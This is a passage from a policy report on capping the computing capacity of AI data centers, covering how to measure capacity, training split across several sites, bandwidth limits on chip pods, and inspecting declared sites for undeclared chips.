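TPP gives a consistent answer only for chips whose speed doubles when the length of the numbers halves. One exception is El Capitan, a scientific supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that became the world's fastest in November 2024. Lockwood's *El Capitan* reports that it had 44,544 AMD MI300A chips at its debut. Scientists usually run simulations with 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over many steps, so the official ranking also uses 64 bits. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* gives a theoretical 64-bit peak of 2.746 × 10^18 FLOP/s and notes that operators of AI supercomputers quote their speeds for shorter numbers.

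The lower-precision figures below are estimates that assume an MI300A is about as fast as an H100 at 16 and 8 bits and gains as much from sparsity, which is roughly accurate.

| Way of measuring El Capitan | FLOP/s | Above 10^19? | Above 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured on a benchmark | 1.7 × 10^18 | No | No |
| 64-bit, theoretical peak | 2.7 × 10^18 | No | No |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | 4.4 × 10^19 | Yes | No |
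| 8-bit, theoretical peak | 8.8 × 10^19 | Yes | No |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 1.8 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |

El Capitan would comply with ControlAI's hard limit of 10^19 FLOP/s by the measure its users care about, but would far exceed it by the measure that matters for AI. It would exceed a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s only under the most expansive way of counting.

Converting to TPP narrows this range but doesn't remove it. At 64 bits, El Capitan's peak gives a TPP of about 176 million, equal to 11,100 H100s. At 16 bits, the estimate is about 705 million, equal to 44,500 H100s. The chip is about sixteen times faster at 16 bits than at 64, so multiplying by the bit length corrects for only part of the gain. MIRI's formula doesn't specify which precision to use when a chip supports several. A cap would have to, and the safest choice is the one with the highest TPP, since a violator could use that precision.

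Biden's order measured capacity "for training AI", which suggests using shorter number formats rather than 64-bit ones. SB 1047's test was whether the machines could be used for training AI. MIRI's draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. Scher and colleagues say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they would cover any cluster above the threshold whose chips could be set up to train or run AI. Whether a government should then exempt a laboratory like Livermore is a separate political question.

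### Peak speed and usable speed

All of these definitions rely on peak speed, which no real workload reaches. Tom's Hardware objects that El Capitan's theoretical figure assumes every component runs at full speed with perfect scaling, which isn't feasible. The machine achieved 63 percent of its peak on the ranking's benchmark. Press reports confuse the two numbers. For example, ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings* lists the benchmark result as the machine's peak.

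The gap between a data center's peak and actual computing speed depends on the speed of its memory and network, so two sites with the same peak can differ greatly in how fast they train a model. A cap on peak speed would treat them alike, and the owner of a site with an old, slow network could fairly complain that the cap counts operations the site could never perform.

A cap based on measured performance would be fairer but harder to enforce. Unlike operators competing for a high ranking, operators under a cap would want a low score, and they could get one by running the test badly. Scores can also change as operators tune a machine or use more of its hardware. El Capitan's benchmark speed had risen to 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s by November 2025. Testing requires access to the machine, and El Capitan's operators planned to move it to a classified network. Peak speed is an upper limit that better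 software cannot raise, so a cap based on it stays valid even if the operator is more skilled than the regulator expected.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of a chip, including its fast memory, matter for training, but think they matter less than operations per second.

### Why MIRI also counts memory

MIRI's draft adds a memory test to the speed test. A cluster is covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the threshold. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has only the speed test. Scher and colleagues say the memory test is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, in which a violator divides a training run among many small groups of chips, each below the threshold.

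Limiting memory is useful because, in the simplest form of this scheme, each group holds a complete copy of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for around 80 billion weights. Without a memory test, a violator could train larger models on slower chips that have more memory. For example, a group of 32 chips with half the H100's speed and twice its memory (160 gigabytes each) would be exactly at the speed limit and would have 5,120 gigabytes, enough for 320 billion weights. The memory test would limit the group to eight of these chips.

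The test is less useful for a cap on large sites. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a data center full of H100s has about 8 million gigabytes of memory, far more than any single model needs, so a violator has little reason to seek out chips with extra memory. The test could still change how large a site appears relative to the cap. El Capitan has 5.7 million gigabytes of memory, equal to that of about 71,000 H100s, while its 16-bit speed equals that of about 44,500.

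### Installed, theoretical and powered capacity

A cap also has to specify which chips on the premises count. Suppose the two halls have one owner, who has 120,000 H100-equivalents there, 110,000 of them connected and 10,000 in crates. The electricity supply for the computers is 85 megawatts, enough to run about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

| Measure | What it counts | H100-equivalents | FLOP/s |
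|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Every chip on the premises | 120,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Theoretical maximum of the cluster | Chips that are connected | 110,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Powered capacity | Chips the site can run at once | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^20 |

The site violates a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s by the first two measures and just complies by the third.

Powered capacity is the easiest of these to check from outside, since power lines and cooling equipment are hard to conceal. The American government already uses electricity to define large data centers for permitting. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 megawatts could run about 118,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat fewer if it also had to power the cooling.

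A legal limit on electricity has serious drawbacks, though. New chips do more work per watt, so a limit in megawatts would allow more computing every year. An owner could also add generators or run more chips at reduced power. Electricity use is also a poor measure of useful work. Lockwood reports that El Capitan drew 30 megawatts during the benchmark, 86 percent of its peak power, while running at 63 percent of its peak speed.

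The theoretical maximum in Biden's order is harder to audit. An inspector would have to trace which machines are connected by fast links, and the owner could change those links after the inspector left.

Installed capacity is the easiest measure to audit for anyone allowed inside. The inspector counts the chips of each model and multiplies by the model's rated speed. MIRI's draft would require countries to register the type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, along with the connections between them. It would also count broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide capacity by calling it defective. A cap that used this rule would be strict on honest operators, who keep spare chips to replace failures. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in use and 3,000 in a storeroom would exceed a limit of 101,000, so its owner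 would have to keep the spares elsewhere or run fewer chips.

A chip's rated speed normally comes from its manufacturer. A government that made its own chips could understate their speed, so inspectors would need to test a sample. They would need far less access to test one chip than to test a whole cluster, and a chip that runs faster than declared would show that the declaration is false.

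## Training across several sites, and limits on the links between them

Several sites that each pass all of these tests can still work together on a training run that the cap is meant to prevent. This is the strongest technical objection to capping each site separately. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take an estimated 290 days at a single 10^20 FLOP/s site, but fifteen such sites working together with no loss of efficiency would finish it in 19 days, about as fast as Colossus 2.

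In practice, separated sites lose some efficiency. If N sites of equal speed share a run, the training-time formula becomes

T = C / (N × P × U × E)

E is the fraction of the sites' combined useful work that remains after losses from distance. If E is close to 1, a developer can offset a low cap by using more sites. E depends on how much data the sites must exchange and how fast the links between them are.

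### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In pre-training, chips process a batch of data, calculate a small change to each weight and combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips normally update each other several times a second. The list of changes, known as the gradient, has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

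The simplest way to divide training is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates the traffic for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly on groups of 128 H100s. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 810 gigabytes, and each group finishes its share of a batch every 6.2 seconds. To keep up, each group must send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second.

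A typical home connection uploads data over 17,000 times more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

### Low-communication training

Low-communication training lets the groups exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the total change each has made and start again from the shared result. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues tested up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in the model's performance.

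Developers can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both in *Covenant-72B*. From every 4,096 values, their system sent the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Each group stored what it left out and added it to later exchanges. The groups also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

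The losses grow with the number of groups. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect on DiLoCo as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 groups gives a factor of about 6. The next table applies this trend to a run that matches 10^27 FLOP of ordinary training, with each site acting as one group at 40 percent utilization. For comparison, the columns for dedicated fiber assume a 5 percent delay, taken from a study described below.

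| Number of sites | 10^20 FLOP/s each, dedicated fiber | 10^20 FLOP/s each, low-communication | 10^19 FLOP/s each, dedicated fiber | 10^19 FLOP/s each, low-communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 days | 290 days | 8 years | 8 years |
| 8 | 38 days | 54 days | 380 days | 540 days |
| 15 | 20 days | 33 days | 200 days | 330 days |
| 100 | 3 days | 7 days | 30 days | 71 days |

These figures are rough because the trend comes from models far smaller than the ones a cap is meant to prevent. But the loss would have to be many times larger for linked sites to have the same breakout time as a single site. Under ControlAI's hard limit, linking a hundred sites would cut the breakout time from eight years to about ten weeks.

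### Epoch AI's study of a run across 23 sites

A large company can link its data centers without using the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over many sites if no single location could supply the electricity. In its scenario, data centers sit beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

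The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and combine their gradients after every batch, about once every five seconds. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, so the run would take at most 5 percent longer even if the chips sat idle during the exchanges. A signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the full length of the fiber. Capacity is the harder requirement, because each pair of neighboring sites would need a link of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of one large transatlantic cable.

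Such a network would still be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for the switches, against about $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. It concludes that the run is technically feasible, with at most five days of delay and less than 1 percent added to construction costs.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Separate sites add points of failure and complicate the engineering, and laying fiber across state lines requires many permits. A capacity cap would change that calculation by making it illegal to build such large campuses.

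The design wouldn't work unchanged at sites small enough to meet the proposed caps. Every site, however small, has to pass on the gradient for the whole model. The smallest site in the study has about 1,530 server racks, whose network ports can carry 44 petabits a second in total. A site at 10^20 FLOP/s, counted at 16 bits, would have about 500 of these racks and 15 petabits a second, slightly more than the 12 it needs for links to two neighbors. A site at 10^19 FLOP/s would have only 1.5 petabits a second. A cap at either level would therefore make a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP much harder to spread across sites. It would hinder a run of 10^27 FLOP less, because the model and its gradient would be roughly seven times smaller.

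### Companies linking their own sites

Some frontier developers already train models across more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centers are not public. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centers in different regions to train models across sites.

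These examples are reason to take the technique seriously, but they fall well short of Epoch AI's scenario. Training across neighboring buildings is much easier than training across sites in several states, and Nvidia's long-distance test used only two sites.

Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish this kind of training, which they call distributed, from decentralized training, in which many independent people or companies contribute chips over the internet. A company linking its own sites is the more immediate threat to a capacity cap because it already has enough chips for a frontier run. It is also easier to regulate, because the sites are large, one organization coordinates them, and the links between them are major construction projects. A government that can enforce a cap on each site knows whom to hold responsible for a run across several.

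### Volunteers on the internet

In decentralized projects, each contributor is far below any proposed cap on data centers, so such a cap does not affect them. So far, their combined training runs have been small. The table lists four of the largest, with training compute calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training total (FLOP) | Participants | Evidence on efficiency |
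|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved; up to 14 groups with 112 H100s | About 16 percent of the time went on exchanging updates |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved | Scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in one comparison |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to anyone; at least eight B200s per group | Scored close to Llama 2 70B, which took 1.8 times the computation |
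| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open to anyone; 330 contributors | 63 percent as efficient as a centralized run on H100s |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of this kind, in both computation and model size. The model was trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave during the run. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a respectable result under those conditions. The comparison does not rule out a loss of efficiency from training over a distance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Better data could have made up for such a loss.

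*Agora* (2026), a report by the company Pluralis Research on its Pluralis-8B run, provides the most direct measurement. Contributors, most of them using consumer GPUs, joined and left throughout the 40 days of training. The run processed 37 percent fewer tokens per unit of computing power than a centralized one, but the model was only slightly worse than a centrally trained equivalent.

Even if the loss is small, volunteers are limited by how few chips they have. Epoch AI estimated that the largest network active at the end of 2025 ran at 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, less than a quarter of what one site at ControlAI's hard limit could do. At that time, the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs. Their computation has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a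 half years if both trends held.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training runs will catch up with the largest centralized ones this decade, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough hardware. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

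That reassurance is about keeping pace with the frontier, but a legal threshold doesn't rise as the frontier advances. If the compute used in decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 10^27 in late 2028, even if the frontier had by then moved far beyond both. All four runs in the table already exceed the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring. INTELLECT-1's groups averaged eight H100s each, half the size of the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored.

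Reinforcement learning is even better suited to volunteers' computers. When Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2, more than 800 computers generated the model's attempts at problems. Those computers did four times as much work as the ones doing the training.

Some projects also aim to operate without a central organizer. Kryś and colleagues found that none had fully done so yet, but if one did, a government would have nobody to order to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards a broader version of this worry as the strongest sceptical position in the field. It cites Mueller, who argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling all such computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Volunteer networks are currently too small to train frontier models, which weakens his argument for those models. For any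 fixed threshold, however, his argument gets stronger each year that the networks grow.

### Counting linked sites as one

The most obvious response is to treat linked sites as a single data center and apply the cap to their combined computing capacity. Regulators could do this with existing legal tests for a cluster, without new technology. Epoch AI's 6-petabit-per-second links are 20,000 times faster than the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the Commerce Department's proposal, so all 23 sites would count as one cluster.

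The rule should have little effect on text inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s answering users in text needs to receive at most 85 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 66 megabytes a second, or half a gigabit, which is 2 percent of the 25 Gbit/s at which chips count as connected under MIRI's draft. The rule would affect cloud companies more, because they use fast links between data centers for backups and for moving customers' files. They would have to slow those links down or have the sites counted together.

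A test based on link speed can miss low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart assume that the published methods can make exchanges 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 would then take about 13 megabytes a second per group, or roughly 0.1 Gbit/s, far below any of the thresholds. MIRI's definition would still cover such training, because it also includes chips that are networked to perform work together, whatever the speed of the link. But inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing, which a capacity cap was meant to make unnecessary.

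### Adding up each owner's sites

A government could instead ignore the links and cap each owner's total computing capacity. Fifteen sites owned by one company would then share one allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP would again take 290 days. Inspectors would need only ownership records and chip counts, both of which a cap on single sites requires anyway.

This would be by far the most expensive response for ordinary services. A company would have to run its entire business on about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity and could not serve more users by opening another building. The rule would restrict inference even though it is meant to prevent joint training.

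Rented chips remain a gap in the rule. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. This would be hard to detect unless the providers shared customer information, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Counting rented chips toward their user's total would cover such a run, but it would not help against a project with many contributors, such as the 330 behind Pluralis-8B, unless the law treated the company that organized the project as the user of all their chips.

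### Limiting the data that leaves each group of chips

Training sends far more data over long distances than inference does, so a limit on bandwidth would hinder training while still allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips. Chips inside a pod would keep their fast connections, but special networking equipment would restrict traffic between the pod and everything else to about 1 megabit a second in each direction. They give the following estimates for one pod and a model the size of Llama 3.1.

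| Activity | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Low-communication training | 13 megabytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Text inference | up to 85 kilobytes |

Ordinary training has to transfer about 1.5 million times as much data as inference. Low-communication methods reduce this to about 150 times as much, so a limit on data transfer could still permit inference while making training roughly 100 times slower.

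A limit on data rates has to apply inside the site, because a limit at the outer boundary that left room for user traffic would also leave room for low-communication training. A data center with 100,000 H100s would exchange about 66 megabytes a second with its users in text alone, while low-communication training would need only 13. A capacity cap supported only by slower links between buildings would stop the kind of training Epoch AI describes, but not the low-communication kind used for Covenant-72B.

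If pods worked as intended, they would also reduce the need for a cap on the whole site. One pod of 128 H100s has a peak of about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would take about 620 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP alone. A government worried mainly about pre-training could therefore let a site have any number of pods, but one worried about large numbers of AI workers would still need the site cap, since every pod could run copies of a finished model.

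A bandwidth limit would make inference less convenient. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that allows fast connections at set times, such as once every 48 hours. Models that produce images, audio or video might exceed the limit, and some pods would need extra oversight to run them. A well-chosen limit would have little effect on text services.

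Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect the equipment to be ready in under two years. Existing technology would need only small changes, and inspectors would not have to see the model, its data or its code. They would need physical access, though, and cameras and spot checks to confirm that a pod had no other means of communication. Whoever controls the building could also replace the equipment quickly if the government abandoned the agreement.

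The margin between training and inference could also shrink. Scher and Thiergart examined an alternative to data parallelism that gives each pod a few of the model's layers, which requires sending far less data than exchanging full gradients. Even with an assumed 100-fold improvement, training under their limit would run about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama 3.1's did. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and would need regular revision. A change in how developers train models could weaken the limits more than any improvement in compression. If developers used most of their computation to have models generate training data, most of the work would be inference, which bandwidth limits would not slow.

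### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* develops the idea into a product design. The company is building the system, so its performance figures are a vendor's own analysis. Each pod would be one rack of 72 GPUs, with traffic limited to 1 gigabit a second in each direction. A router would send every user's request to a randomly chosen pod, which would make it harder to combine pods for a training run. The pods would also have too little memory to train a very large model. Lucid Computing puts today's largest model at about 6 trillion weights, and calculates that training one ten times that size would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods for a single copy.

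Lucid Computing claims that training a model of that size under the restrictions would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long, as it would without them. Its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times. It produced these numbers with an AI research tool and says it resolved uncertain assumptions in the violator's favor. At least one assumption appears to do the opposite. Lucid Computing assumes a rack is nearly twice as fast as Epoch AI's study implies, which makes the unrestricted run look faster and the penalty larger. With Epoch AI's figure, the minimum would be closer to 200 times, which would still be a strong deterrent if the rest of the analysis is right.

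More importantly, Lucid Computing acknowledges that the design's guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier and for entirely new training methods. The design's bandwidth limit is 1,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's, partly to leave room for images. The system might therefore support an agreement not to build models larger than today's, but it would not be enough to enforce a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, like MIRI's.

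Lucid Computing estimates that the 1-gigabit limit would not affect inference for a compliant operator. The larger drawback is that pods could only run inference. When an AI agent needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid Computing calls this restriction to inference the most burdensome requirement for developers, and it would be particularly disruptive for fine-tuning and experimental research. According to the brief, nobody had yet built the system or tested it against a determined opponent. The company planned a trial version at a partner's cluster over the following months.

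### Chips that accept only approved connections

Another option is to build the restriction into the chips. In a "fixed set", a manufacturer would make a group of chips that could communicate at high speed only with each other. If no set could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, an owner could not turn two compliant data halls into one cluster by running a cable between them. The lists of approved connections in *Keep the Future Human* are a more adjustable form of the same idea.

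For inference, the size of the set matters most. Scher and Thiergart note that about ten chips can hold some of the best models of 2024, but that sets of around 128 are considerably more efficient. Limiting sets to 100,000 chips would therefore not noticeably affect inference, while limiting them to eight would rule out some large models. A size fixed at the factory could become a problem if useful models outgrew it. Approved lists avoid this because an authority could change them, but someone would then have to protect the power to change them.

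Supporters disagree about how soon this could work. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in its plan for a pause but notes that some of the plan's mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing servers would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and waiting for them to replace most of the current stock would take two to five. The slower estimates seem safer for planning, because a feature that protects a phone from thieves may not withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to study it.

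Approved connections also address only part of the problem. They control which chips form a fast cluster, but low-communication training doesn't need fast connections between clusters. A government would also have to limit the data leaving each cluster, and that limit would face the same difficulties as the limit for pods.

### Restricting research on distributed training

All of these limits weaken as training methods need less communication. In Scher and Thiergart's example, another 100-fold reduction would nearly close the remaining gap between low-communication training and text inference. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft could slow this trend. Scher and colleagues count strategies for dividing a run among chips as training methods, so the technical body that keeps the draft's list of approved methods could leave low-communication training off it.

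Banning research on decentralized training would not burden existing inference services and would need no new equipment, but governments would have to be willing to ban a field with legitimate uses. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research, partly because the methods let them reuse older hardware and keep a training run going when machines fail. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized training could let hospitals or companies contribute private data without handing it over, and could keep control of AI from being concentrated in a few firms.

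The ban also comes too late to keep existing methods secret. DiLoCo has been public since 2023, and the methods behind Covenant-72B have been published, so anyone designing a bandwidth limit has to assume that violators already know how to use them. The ban could still slow the next round of improvements.

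## Inspecting declared sites and finding undeclared ones

Limits on capacity, on links between sites and on research all depend on officials knowing where the chips are. No country has a capacity cap yet, so the closest guides are MIRI's draft agreement, which describes how governments would register and inspect AI chips, and US export controls, under which officials already try to check where exported chips end up.

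### Declaring a site and its chips

Enforcement would begin with operators declaring what they own. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to find its clusters above the 16-chip threshold, move them into declared facilities and send a register of them to the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest clusters. Those above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Tracking down the rest could take two years, far longer than the 120 days the draft allows. Enforcing a capacity cap of 10^19 FLOP/s or more depends mainly on monitoring the first group, since a site with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents can't exceed the cap alone.

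An operator could leave chips off its declaration, so officials need a second record to check it against. A registry would give each AI chip an identity at the factory and record every sale and move until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to how governments account for nuclear material. It rates a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. In MIRI's draft, monitoring starts when a plant makes the processors and memory, and continues through testing, packaging and installation. The draft requires any plant that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips.

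Inspectors can subtract the number of chips an owner declares from the number the registry shows the owner received. If the registry shows 108,000 H100s and the owner declares 100,000, the owner has to explain where the other 8,000 are.

American records don't yet allow this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that export filings give totals of past shipments but don't show what a site holds today. Only one group of approved foreign data centers has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. They suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, set up a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. Including chips that change owners abroad would require help from resellers and foreign governments, and they doubt every country would cooperate.

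### Counting what is there

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the visit before an inspection. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, compare them with the operator's equipment database and take photographs. Their report lists any discrepancies and can lead to another visit or affect license renewal.

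Inspectors also have to confirm that the equipment works and that their guides are who they claim to be. In 2026, an American indictment accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and of deceiving inspectors. A printed serial number is weak evidence by itself. Recent AI chips hold a unique cryptographic key, which inspectors can check while a chip is switched on to get stronger evidence of its identity.

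Export inspectors mostly check for missing chips, while an inspector enforcing a capacity cap has to check for extra ones. Checking a sample of listed serial numbers won't reveal chips that aren't on the list, so the inspector has to pick racks at random and count every chip in them. Suppose a site has 500 racks, roughly the number at 10^20 FLOP/s, and 50 of them hold unregistered chips. A random sample of 44 racks has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of the 50. If only five racks hold unregistered chips, the inspector needs a sample of 300 for the same confidence, so it makes sense to count all 500.

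Inspectors can check a declaration against the site's electricity use. A site that declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, should draw about 85 megawatts for computing at full load. If it draws 100 megawatts, either its chips are less efficient than declared or about 18,000 H100-equivalents are missing from the declaration. Electricity use that matches the declaration doesn't rule out undeclared chips, because chips that are switched off draw no power. Inspectors can also examine the network equipment to see how many machines the site can connect and whether fast links leave the premises, which matters if the law counts linked sites together.

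Visits are expensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald expect would still leave a gap. They would let accredited private auditors share the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. They also describe two cheaper ways to check on a chip between visits:

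- An official names a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Data centers replace chips anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.
- A chip answers messages from servers at known locations, and the delay shows how far away it could be. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

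Nvidia is developing a version of the second method. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported chips.

Neither method helps much to enforce a capacity cap. Recalling a listed chip reveals nothing about unlisted ones. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the request was sent, that shows only that the chip is within 100 kilometers. This is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two halls on neighboring campuses.

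### Changes and breaches

A count of the chips at a site becomes outdated when more chips arrive, so MIRI's draft would require at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within one country. The technical body would have to approve the move, and its inspectors could watch. Under a capacity cap, this would let officials stop a delivery that would put a site over the limit.

If a site exceeded the cap, a regulator could order the operator to remove the excess chips and withdraw the operator's license if it refused. Switching the excess chips off would be quicker, but inspectors would have to keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the dependable last resort for any declared facility, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. This works when the operator is a company under its own government's orders,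 but it is little help when the operator is a government that has decided to break an agreement.

Scher and colleagues would enforce the agreement against states through economic sanctions, visa bans and a presumption that countries outside it can't buy AI chips. They would also allow narrowly targeted military strikes on a project to build superintelligence, but only as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear program.

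These measures are poorly suited to a capacity cap. Exceeding a data center's limit by 5 percent is less serious than trying to build superintelligence, and few governments would risk a confrontation over it. A treaty with a cap would need penalties that grew with the excess, or countries might learn that small violations go unpunished. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze responses to violations, so their findings cover only whether inspectors would notice one.

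### Counting hardware and reconstructing work

Verifying a limit on training runs requires everything described above and much more. In compute accounting, a method Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs every job its chips have run. Another party reruns some of those jobs on a separate cluster to check that the log is accurate. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip time is not enough for a prohibited run.

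Logs from Colossus 2 would have to account for about 95 percent of a year's work to rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, because the site could finish one in 20 days. The cluster for rerunning jobs would need hardware that both governments trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It would also handle the developer's code and data, and possibly the model itself. An inspector can count chips without logs, a trusted cluster, or access to the developer's code, data or model.

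*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to divide verification into four goals. Two concern declared work. Officials must confirm that models and their outputs come from the process the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rules require. The other two concern undeclared work. Officials must account for everything that known data centers do, and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Under a capacity cap, officials don't need to pursue either goal for declared work and only have to count the chips at known data centers, but finding hidden chips is as hard as before.

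To reach these goals, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. The table groups together the three that depend on people. Its last column applies the layers to a capacity cap, which Baker and colleagues did not have in mind.

| Layer | Use in verifying declared work | Possible use under a capacity cap |
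|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record traces of what each chip did | Prove each chip's identity |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | Show which chips work together |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared jobs add up to the total | Estimate how many chips are running |
| Whistleblowers, interviews with staff, national intelligence | Expose false declarations | Expose unregistered chips and hidden sites |

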